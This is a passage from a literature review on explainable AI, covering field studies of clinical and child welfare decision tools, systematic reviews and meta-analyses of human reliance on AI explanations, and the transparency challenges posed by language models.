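The best-supported remedy is to interrupt people's first reaction, for example by asking for their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The interruptions reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones. Asking for an answer first also doesn't always prevent over-reliance, since the medical students answered first in every case and still gave up many correct answers.

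The effect of showing uncertainty is less clear than Khanna and colleagues suggest. Some of their students saw a single recommendation, while others saw percentages for different answers. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and 6.6 points with percentages, which the researchers describe as a perverse effect of showing uncertainty. But the difference between those two losses is small compared with the margin of error. Among students who saw explanations of wrong advice, those shown percentages still put more weight on the right answer (11.6%, against 7.3%). They did worse when the AI was right (91.7%, against 95.6%). Showing percentages apparently made students somewhat more cautious in general, which would help overall only if the AI were wrong at least about half the time.

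Khanna and colleagues recommend giving explanations selectively and estimate that this would be worth 43% more to US-style healthcare than explaining everything.

The figure comes from a calculation that puts a dollar value on diagnostic errors, and the team did not test the policy. At 73% accuracy, showing explanations only when the AI was right would raise the average gain from 3.3 points to at most 4.6. A real system could only estimate when it was right, so it would still show explanations for its confident mistakes.

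Anik and Bunt gave 32 people short or detailed explanations of an AI's training data, and let some of them open the details on request. The detailed explanations took more effort to read, but people preferred them, trusted the AI more and felt that they understood it better. Opening details on request did not reliably make the reading easier. Anik and Bunt point out that the detailed version succeeded by the usual measures, although people may have overestimated how much they understood. They tried to measure actual understanding by asking participants to critique the AI, but found that people could draw different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information.

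The main proposal for organizations is to train their staff. General AI education may not be enough, since the AI students were the ones who expected to repair a robot with numbers they could not interpret. Training on specific mistakes could work better, as it did when Mozannar and colleagues taught people when to ignore an AI that was looking for traffic lights. A company could test this by showing half its staff examples of convincing explanations for wrong advice, then comparing how much wrong advice each half accepted.

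Companies would also have to change how they judge success, since a pitfall can increase the number of employees who use a tool. A team is much more likely to notice a pitfall if it has to report how often users accept wrong advice.

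## Field studies of deployed decision support

Most of the evidence on explainability pitfalls comes from experiments in which participants saw the explanation without having to open it and did not have to defend their decisions afterwards. At work, people can leave an explanation unopened, and they are held responsible for the outcome. Field researchers can observe how much time people spend on each case, who else becomes involved and who takes the blame. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a public agency, argues that trials of isolated tasks miss the time limits, scarce resources and organizational pressures that shape how people make decisions.

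Observation can also reveal why people don't use an explanation. Most of the clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed did not know that Epic's sepsis score came with a list of factors. A usage log could not have distinguished them from clinicians who knew about the list but didn't need it or didn't have time to open it.

### A graph instead of an explanation

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually cannot diagnose the disorder with confidence until a child is one or two years old, but treatment helps more if it starts before six months. They judge largely by watching how the infant moves, and one described this judgment as a gut feeling.

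The developers, two of whom specialized in XAI, expected clinicians to want an explanation of how the model worked. They had already applied XAI methods to the model, but thought none of the results would satisfy a clinician. When asked what explanations they would need, the clinicians could not say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the developers got permission to try the software in the clinic, where the team recruited nine infants and three clinicians. One researcher, wearing scrubs, observed the clinicians for 73 hours. The team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on an infant's further treatment.

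The team first showed clinicians only the risk figure, hoping the lack of an explanation would prompt questions. The software gave the first infant a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed, shrugged and asked nothing. It gave the second infant 1% too, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a specialist in the condition, asked whether she could see what in the video the model had based its figure on.

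The developers of a model that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video decided how to explain its predictions after watching clinicians disagree. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and two did not. The first clinician replayed the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen and hardly speaking, until the others saw the signs too. The team then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with higher predicted risk. For one infant, the overall risk was 8% and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that a clenched fist without other signs was usually a coincidence.

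The eighth infant was the hardest case, with the software giving a 76% risk of cerebral palsy and the clinicians thinking the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She watched the video again and did a formal movement assessment, on which the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the infant more closely.

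Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians wanted to test the output against their own judgment and had little interest in how the model worked. They connect this to "evaluative AI", Tim Miller's later proposal that systems offer evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one and justifying it. The graph fits this proposal only partly, because it helps clinicians find evidence but accompanies a single risk figure and does not set out a case for any alternative.

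The graph also shows when the predicted risk was high, but not why. The clinicians inferred that the clenched fist was the reason, but the model may have responded to something else in those seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians could come to believe that the software reasons as they do and not check it carefully enough. When its prediction differs from their judgment, they may assume they are wrong, as Hanne first did with the eighth infant.

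It is unclear from this study whether the graph made the clinicians more accurate. About one in ten infants in the screening program has cerebral palsy, so a random group of nine would include no cases 39% of the time. The researchers do not report how the eighth infant developed. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the project and served as informants, but the other two collected and analyzed the data.

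### One radiology department out of three

Replaying the evidence also mattered in a much larger study at a US teaching hospital. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists for ten months, starting in January 2019. They spent more than 500 hours in three departments, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had its own AI tool, and the radiologists looked at its result after forming their own opinion. None of the tools gave reasons, and all of them disagreed with the radiologists in most of the observed cases. Only the radiologists who looked for lung cancer used the results regularly.

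| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans, viewable from many angles | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| What the AI showed | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists found hardest | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality was malignant | Little; they thought the task straightforward |
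| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area closely, then accepted or overruled the AI | Took a quick look and dismissed the AI | Looked at the same images again and kept their answer |

When the lung tool circled something unexpected, radiologists zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighboring slices and compared older scans. In one case the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks took extra time, but the tool helped these radiologists avoid overlooking a nodule among hundreds of similar white circles, which they constantly worried about.

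The breast radiologists had less time and probably less to gain. Each typically saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. The tool mostly pointed out more places to look, but the radiologists had more trouble deciding whether a finding was malignant than spotting it. The tool also marked many harmless calcium deposits, so the radiologists got used to dismissing its marks.

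In the bone-age department, radiologists compared a child's hand X-ray with standard images for ages one year apart. They could not see how the tool arrived at an age such as 11 years and 8 months. They could check its estimate only against the X-ray and textbook they had already used to reach their own, and they rarely learned anything new by looking again.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to interrogate an AI's output if the AI reduces their uncertainty and they have time and rich evidence to check it against. The departments differed in all these respects, so the comparison cannot show which matters most. It also cannot show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses, because the researchers had no data on patients' long-term health outcomes. Dismissing the breast tool's marks quickly may even have been sensible if most of them were false alarms.

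Radiologists in all three departments in the study routinely viewed the AI's results, but two of the three tools rarely affected a diagnosis. A hospital that judged the tools by counting views would have wrongly recorded all three as successful.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made the calls

The developers of Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital, decided not to explain its predictions. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the two-and-a-half-year project from the inside, drawing on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by a separately funded anthropologist. A neural network estimates the risk of sepsis every hour for patients in the emergency department. A nurse from the hospital's rapid-response team monitors the results on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor decides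 whether to treat.

The team left out explanations because experts disagree about how to define sepsis and do not fully understand how it develops, and because hospitals follow the same treatment guidelines whatever its cause. Another reason was that doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, as long as they know how often the tests are wrong.

Unlike a laboratory test, which usually adds a new measurement, a risk score may repeat information the doctor has already considered. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis, and a fast heart rate triples the odds, which raises the chance to 25%. If the score is high only because of the heart rate, the doctor's estimate should stay at 25%. A doctor who treats the score as new evidence of the same strength would triple the odds again and arrive at 50%. A list of the factors behind the score could prevent this mistake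 if it was faithful to the model.

Sendak and colleagues built trust in other ways. They trained the model on the hospital's own records and tested it on patients from a later six-month period. They presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and clinicians reviewed patients' charts to help choose the alarm threshold. Four clinicians tried the system for three months before it went live. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve.

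Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modeled on a prescription drug label. It covered much of the information pathologists had asked for before using an AI, including how the developers had tested the model and where not to use it, such as in intensive care. The sheet stated that the model did not explain its high scores.

The nurse's call was partly a response to an earlier warning system, which had displayed over 100 pop-ups a day for some patients. Staff canceled 86% of its notifications. Sepsis Watch still produced many false alarms. It classed patients with scores above 60% as high-risk, but only 20% of them turned out to have sepsis, so doctors probably should not read a score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis.

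Doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, and Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer. The nurses began opening the patient's chart before they phoned so that they could describe the whole clinical picture, a step the designers had not planned. Sendak and colleagues maintain that the model's outputs did not need explanations, but acknowledge that clinical decisions did, and that connecting the outputs to those decisions took a great deal of work.

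The nurse explained why the patient might have sepsis, not why the model gave a high score. In that respect, the explanation resembles the invented reasons for the Frogger agent's moves. But the Frogger software always gave a reason, while a nurse who found nothing worrying in the chart could tell the doctor so. The nurse's check is not fully independent, because a nurse who already knows the score is high may look harder for signs of sepsis.

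Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did "repair work" because the new system had disrupted how people worked together. Nurses now had to phone doctors to raise a possible diagnosis, which reversed the usual hierarchy, and they did so without having examined the patients. They had to deliver the warnings tactfully, and Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work.

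The nurses' calls to doctors also make Sepsis Watch's results harder to interpret. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, hospital managers reported that the system had dramatically improved care, but Elish and Watkins wondered whether care had improved simply because the calls kept sepsis on doctors' minds. A hospital could test this by having nurses make similar calls without the model's predictions.

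### A risk score at a child welfare hotline

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool, which combines hundreds of variables from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who does not want an investigation must go through an override process.

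In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that the score from a child welfare screening tool was still a source of tension after about five years. They observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for about 37.5 hours over two visits within two weeks. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

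How much the workers relied on the score depended partly on information about a family that the tool lacked and on their beliefs about the tool's strengths and weaknesses. They also felt pressure from the organization and knew that the tool predicted something different from what they had to decide. The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years because of serious safety problems (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), while a screener has to decide whether the current report calls for an investigation. A child with almost no records may be in immediate danger, and a complaint about a family with a long history may be baseless. Listing the variables behind the score would not resolve this mismatch.

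An explanation could still have corrected mistaken beliefs about the tool. A companion study by largely the same researchers quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today" (summarized in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). The worker may be right about the family, but nobody could know how much to discount the score without seeing how much the prison term had raised it.

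GroupLens reports that workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations. Rittenhouse (2026) reports that introducing the same tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in screening decisions and in removals from home. These findings are compatible because the first compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, while the second compares them with workers before they had it.

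### A trial of a score without reasons

These observational studies had no control group, but a similar child welfare tool has been tested in a large randomized trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the families for whom workers in another US county could consult the score. The trial covered 4,681 cases, which workers decided in teams of about five. The score was again a number from 1 to 20, and workers could ignore it.

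Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although workers investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Investigations shifted toward children who were more likely to come to harm, though workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

Written notes from team meetings suggest this happened because teams using the tool paid more attention to information the score did not contain, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. They knew that the score summarized past child welfare records, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report. This helped them avoid counting the same evidence twice, even though nobody told them which records had raised a particular family's score.

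The trial is strong evidence that professionals can benefit from a score without an explanation of each case. No group received explanations, so the trial could not test whether adding them would have helped further. The result may also depend on screeners working in teams, since a screener working alone has no colleague to point out that a family's circumstances have changed. One of the tool's developers helped lead the research program that included the trial, but Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records.

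### When people wanted reasons and when they wanted validation

The workers in these studies asked for reasons mainly when the AI contradicted them or when they had to justify an alert to someone else. The cerebral palsy clinicians had no questions about the first infant because they agreed with the software. The emergency doctors at Duke wanted a reason because a nurse was asking them to act. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) notes that people who use algorithms daily stress the need to explain them to each other and to policymakers.

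Validation helped people decide whether a system was worth using at work at all, but good test results could not settle a disagreement over one patient. At Duke, tests on local patients helped persuade hospital leaders and staff to try Sepsis Watch. The bone-age tool had matched specialists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases in published studies, yet the radiologists were still baffled when it contradicted them.

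To settle such disagreements, people looked for something to check the output against.

| Setting | What the AI supplied | What people checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy clinic | The predicted risk for each five seconds of video | The same video, replayed |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | Circles on a CT scan | Neighboring slices, different contrast settings, older scans |
| Sepsis Watch | A risk score every hour | The patient's chart and the emergency doctor's knowledge |
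| Child welfare | A score from 1 to 20 | The current report and what workers knew about the family |

Operators at the German car factory also checked the software's warnings with specialists. Herrmann adds that a company can use a less reliable AI if people oversee it strictly. Doing so saves little if the checking takes longer than the original work. Sporsem and colleagues similarly caution that managers who expect AI to speed up the work may be disappointed, because replaying videos takes time.

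Checking only after a disagreement also misses cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. A hospital could catch some of these by having a second specialist review a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed.

### Whether better explanations would have helped

These studies show that professionals can often manage without explanations of AI. They do not show that explanations would be unhelpful, because most of the professionals were not given a good one. Sepsis Watch gave no explanations, and neither did the three radiology tools. The Norwegian team concluded that XAI methods were unnecessary after failing to produce a satisfactory explanation with them, and never compared a good explanation with the graph.

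The best evidence that an explanation was missing comes from the bone-age department. One radiologist there said she might disagree with the tool if it was relying on the wrist bones, which vary more between children. A saliency map might have shown whether it was. Lebovitz and colleagues found that the developers of the underlying algorithm could produce such maps, but the hospital had not installed them. The map would not have explained the extra eight months in "11 years 8 months", and some radiologists might have ignored it, but it would have addressed a question radiologists were already asking. The hospital could have tested the map by showing it for a random half of the X-rays and having a panel of specialists judge the final answers.

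*Critical Engagement* (2025) makes a broader case for such explanations, arguing that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can decide whether to revise their own judgment, and can improve their practice in the process. The lung radiologists did some of this without explanations, because they could examine the spot the tool had circled.

Researchers can also more easily observe tools that remain in use. According to *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), agencies have dropped several child welfare tools because practitioners found them unreliable or opaque. Researchers who study long-running systems therefore see only workers who have learned to tolerate a tool, and may underestimate the harm caused by a lack of explanation.

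The sites were also unusual in other ways. Duke could afford a full-time employee to work with clinical staff on the new system, and the other US hospital employed leading specialists. Lebovitz and colleagues expect hospitals with fewer resources to engage less with AI results. Such hospitals are also less likely to host a year of observation.

The technology has also changed since 2019, when radiology tools did narrow tasks and could only mark a spot or print an age. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes current systems that match or exceed radiologists' performance. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that sells such software, notes that the evidence on how doctors use AI comes from narrow tools. He suggests that models able to detect many conditions at once could completely change the relationship between doctors and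 AI. Such models could also make a radiologist's check less effective, since a radiologist who is less accurate than the AI will more often be wrong when overruling it.

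## What reviews of the literature show

Systematic reviews cover a whole literature by searching databases with fixed terms and including every paper that meets stated rules. The choice of rules can greatly change the answer, even to a simple question such as how often researchers test explanations on people.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a phrase about testing on people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people,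 or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The figure is so low partly because it counts the other 18,001 papers as untested, although nobody read them. The search phrases did not include "user study" or "participants", which are standard terms in HCI, so the search would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 300 participants" unless it also contained a listed phrase. The 18,254 papers also include any that mention XAI in the abstract, even if the researchers only used an existing method to check their own model.

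Another review shows that Suh and colleagues' count is too low. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) found 206 user studies published by July 2022, which would already be 1.1% of Suh and colleagues' 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they missed nine out of ten tests on people, the true share would be only 7%. They could check this by reading a random 200 of the papers. If 10% of those reported a test on people, the overall share would be about 11%.

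Earlier reviews that Suh and colleagues cite used narrower sets of papers and found much higher shares. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from leading AI conferences, and Wells and Bednarz reviewed papers on explaining reinforcement learning.

| Papers counted | Number of papers | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention XAI (Suh and colleagues) | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| From leading AI conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | 300 | About 20% |
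| On explaining reinforcement learning (Wells and Bednarz) | 25 | 32% |
| On topic, with a phrase about testing on people (Suh and colleagues) | 237 | 54% |

Some XAI papers, such as one that presents a faster way to compute Shapley values, do not need a test on people. People are also poor judges of faithfulness, as the Frogger studies showed. The last row is more worrying, because nearly half of the papers that used terms related to human testing had not tested their method on anyone. Some only compared its output with labels people wrote earlier, and others argued that their method was explainable by design.

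The tests were often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many studies used college students to test tools meant for experts such as doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. Some studies measured little more than whether people found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### What the user studies measure

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI: A Survey of User Studies for Model Explanations* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers that used an explanation method and assessed it with human subjects. The papers came from a search of five years of publications at nine leading HCI and AI venues.

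By the review's classification, 31 of the 97 papers measured trust and 20 measured how well people performed with the AI's help. Only six measured both, so the other 25 trust studies could not show whether extra trust led to better decisions. Most of the trust studies used questionnaires, sometimes with a single statement such as "I trust the system's recommendation". A few counted how often people agreed with the AI, regardless of whether it was right.

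Rong and colleagues also list the results of studies that compared explanations with no explanation. The table counts the papers in their list, and a paper can appear in both columns if its results differed between explanations.

| What researchers measured | Papers with a positive effect | Papers with no clear effect, a mixed effect or a negative one |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| How well people felt they understood the model | 8 | 3 |
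| How well people did on a test of understanding | 8 | 7 |
| Performance with the AI's help | 9 | 3 |

Explanations improved people's sense of understanding more consistently than their actual understanding. In one of the studies, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. This is a good reason to distrust satisfaction scores. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation will raise these scores, whatever its quality.

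A meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis (2025), *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, suggests that the link between explanations and trust is fairly weak. From 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024, they kept 90 studies that reported suitable statistics and combined the numerical results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. This average is hard to interpret because the 90 studies include 17 on data governance and ethics and 30 that measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation. It also cannot show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right.

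Researchers have only recently begun to measure appropriate reliance directly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) collected 729 search results from 2018 onward and kept peer-reviewed experiments that counted how often people followed right and wrong advice. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. This left 22 papers, most published since 2023. Attempts to improve reliance, including explanations, helped in seven papers, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

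### Whether explanations improve joint performance

Counting papers, as the table above does, gives a small study as much weight as a large one and ignores the size of the effect, so the performance row may look more encouraging than it should. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) address both problems with a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and included only papers that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 results.

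To compare results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, people alone get 70% of cases right, and the AI alone gets 78.7%. Together they would get 76.4%, 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the AI alone.

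Explanations made almost no difference to either result. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. But the table mostly compares separate experiments, which differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the average could hide a real benefit. A more informative comparison is between people who see the AI's advice and people who see the same advice with an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues made this comparison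 in an earlier meta-analysis. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites it as showing that explanations often add nothing beyond the AI's prediction.

An average can also combine opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks and found both patterns. People got 81% right when identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People got 55% right when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

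Some explanations may fail because they give people no new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes two experiments on text. In one, three kinds of explanation all helped people detect deception. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations barely helped because they contained little that people could not already see.

Another possibility is that people need practice to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers gave any participants the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g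 = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on only 24 results. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

The idea is promising, but none of the 74 studies randomly varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also count 172 results with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, so the two teams may have sorted the experiments differently. Feedback is much easier to give in an experiment than at work. A child welfare screener may wait two years to learn whether a prediction was right, and may never learn what would have happened after a different decision.

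The newest meta-analysis is more favorable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, and the agents will keep adding new ones. By October 2026 they had screened 15,495 records and included 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 results. Each paper had to report how well people did alone and with the AI, but did not have to report how well the AI did alone. As in 2024, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

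That result may not mean explanations help people judge advice. Scores can rise simply because people agree more often with an AI that is usually right, as with the medical students in Wuhan. The researchers call their comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. The experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks.

### Where the participants come from

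A result from one group of people may not apply to another, and many papers on explainable AI do not report where their participants came from. Peters and Carman searched three databases for studies that had surveyed more than five people about an AI's explanations. Of the 206 papers they kept, 99 did not give the participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 87 had participants only from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), nine had participants only from other countries, and 11 had participants from both.

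The researchers nevertheless tended to write as if their findings applied to everyone. Peters and Carman found at least one unrestricted claim, such as "users prefer" a certain explanation, in 75 of the 107 papers. This test is strict, since a single such claim is enough for a paper to be counted, but the papers with unrestricted claims did not have more diverse samples than the others. Of 34 literature reviews, 32 did not comment on where participants came from, and 28, including Miller's survey of social science research, made unrestricted claims of their own.

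Peters and Carman argue that this matters because people in different cultures explain behavior differently. In several psychology experiments, Americans mostly explained a person's actions by their character or beliefs, while people in India, China, Korea and Saudi Arabia referred more to social roles and circumstances. Most XAI methods describe factors inside the model, which may suit Americans better. Only seven of the 206 papers considered explanations that refer to factors such as social rules or context, and none tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of explanation.

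The argument is plausible but indirect, since people may not want software explained the way they explain each other's behavior. Ehsan's firewall analysts and salespeople also asked about colleagues and company rules, so interest in context may depend as much on the job as on culture. Experiments in several countries could separate the effects of job and culture.

There is even less research on the Global South. For *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (2022), Okolo, Dell and Vashistha searched three databases in 2021, pairing terms for XAI with terms such as "developing countries", "India" and "low-resource". Of 208 results, only 16 papers were about XAI in these regions. Thirteen applied a technical method to data that was at least partly local, but only three involved any people, and only one tried to deploy its system with the intended users. The papers mainly concerned India,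 with little on Africa or Latin America. The search would have missed studies that examined explanations without using the field's vocabulary, and it is now five years old. Okolo and Lin later interviewed 12 practitioners for *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good* (2024). Most knew about XAI, but many did not use it in their projects.

### Explainable to whom

Human-centered XAI began with the question of who needs an explanation, but its evidence represents those people unevenly. Most of these reviews cover XAI as a whole, so not every omission is the fault of the agenda's own researchers. Their interview studies usually describe participants' jobs and experience in detail. Experiments that measure decisions, however, seldom involve the people who would use the system. Of the 22 papers on appropriate reliance, 20 tested novices. Neither kind of study has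 focused much on people subject to an AI's decisions.

The main reason is probably that experiments need many people. Suppose an explanation reduces the share of wrong advice that people accept from 50% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 390 pieces of wrong advice in each group. If each person sees 20 cases and the AI is wrong in four of them, that means about 100 people per group, or more if some people are more trusting than others. Rong and colleagues describe studies with 14 medical professionals and five radiologists, which are far too small to detect such a difference.

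Researchers could get a large enough sample by running the experiment during people's normal work, as Grimon and Mills did in child welfare. An agency that already uses a risk score could add an explanation to a random half of its cases and compare what happens to the children.

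## Explanations from language models and agents

Most of the AI systems in these experiments performed one task, such as scoring a patient's risk, and their users had similar questions. People use large language models for many tasks, such as planning a trip or summarizing a contract, so a design team can't simply collect users' questions as IBM's researchers did.

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, describe several other obstacles. Even a model's makers can't fully predict what it can do. The same prompt may produce different answers, and an update can change the model's behavior without notice. Companies that build applications on a model often reach it through an API, which returns the model's output but hides its internals and training data. Without that access, they can't use many of the usual explanation methods. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, but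 it works by fitting a simple model to the system's behavior, which is hard when the system accepts any text and can produce any text.

Language models also write fluent text about themselves. People ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and take its reply as the explanation.

### Four routes to transparency

Liao and Vaughan wrote a research roadmap a few months after the release of GPT-4. They examined what four established ways of making AI transparent would need in order to work for language models.

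A "model card" reports what a model is for, how its developers trained it and how well it performs, but it is hard to fill in for a model without defined inputs and outputs. Companies often published sample prompts and responses instead, and could pick ones that made the model look good. Leading developers now publish long "system cards" with major models, though ordinary users are not the main audience.

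The second was publishing evaluation results. One collection of tests in 2023 had more than 200 tasks, and Liao and Vaughan asked whom the results were for. A company building a search engine learns little from a model's score on the bar exam, especially if it will adapt the model before using it. Liao and Vaughan also found few published accounts of "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers and outside testers have since published many more. But users of a finished application still have little chance of finding out how often it is wrong on the kind of question they are asking.

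Liao and Vaughan say that explanations, the third route, should at least be faithful to the model, understandable and useful. They cite a study in which users of code-writing tools mostly wanted to learn how to write better prompts, which an explanation of a single output would not teach them. Since then, many models have begun to write out their reasoning before they answer, and many chatbots link to sources, so by default users get something that looks like an explanation.

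The fourth route was to communicate uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but this measures how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true. A correct word may get a low probability only because it has many synonyms. In an experiment with 30 programmers, highlighting the least probable pieces of code gave little benefit. Highlighting the pieces that a second model predicted they were most likely to edit helped them work more efficiently. Researchers have since tested whether stating a chatbot's uncertainty in words helps users.

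### Whether to open the black box

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that "opening the black box" is no longer a sensible goal for ordinary users. In early 2023, a high-school student related to Ehsan asked whether he could use ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he and Riedl had written. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and the publication details. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, a mistake so plausible that Ehsan almost missed it.

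They argue that Nadeem can't inspect the model because it runs on a company's servers, and that even if he could, learning what makes neuron 2142 activate would not help him with his homework.

They suggest explaining the system from the outside instead. Two of their three alternatives, social transparency and showing seams, predate chatbots. The third is to probe the model by splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. Nadeem could ask who wrote the paper and look up the names. If the names were wrong, he would have good reason to doubt the summary, but if they were right, he still would not know whether the framework had two dimensions or three.

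The alternatives suit some uses better than others. Colleagues' records help salespeople who get similar recommendations every week, but few people will have asked a chatbot about the same paper as Nadeem. A warning that the chatbot sometimes invents references would apply to every user, but it would not tell Nadeem which ones to doubt.

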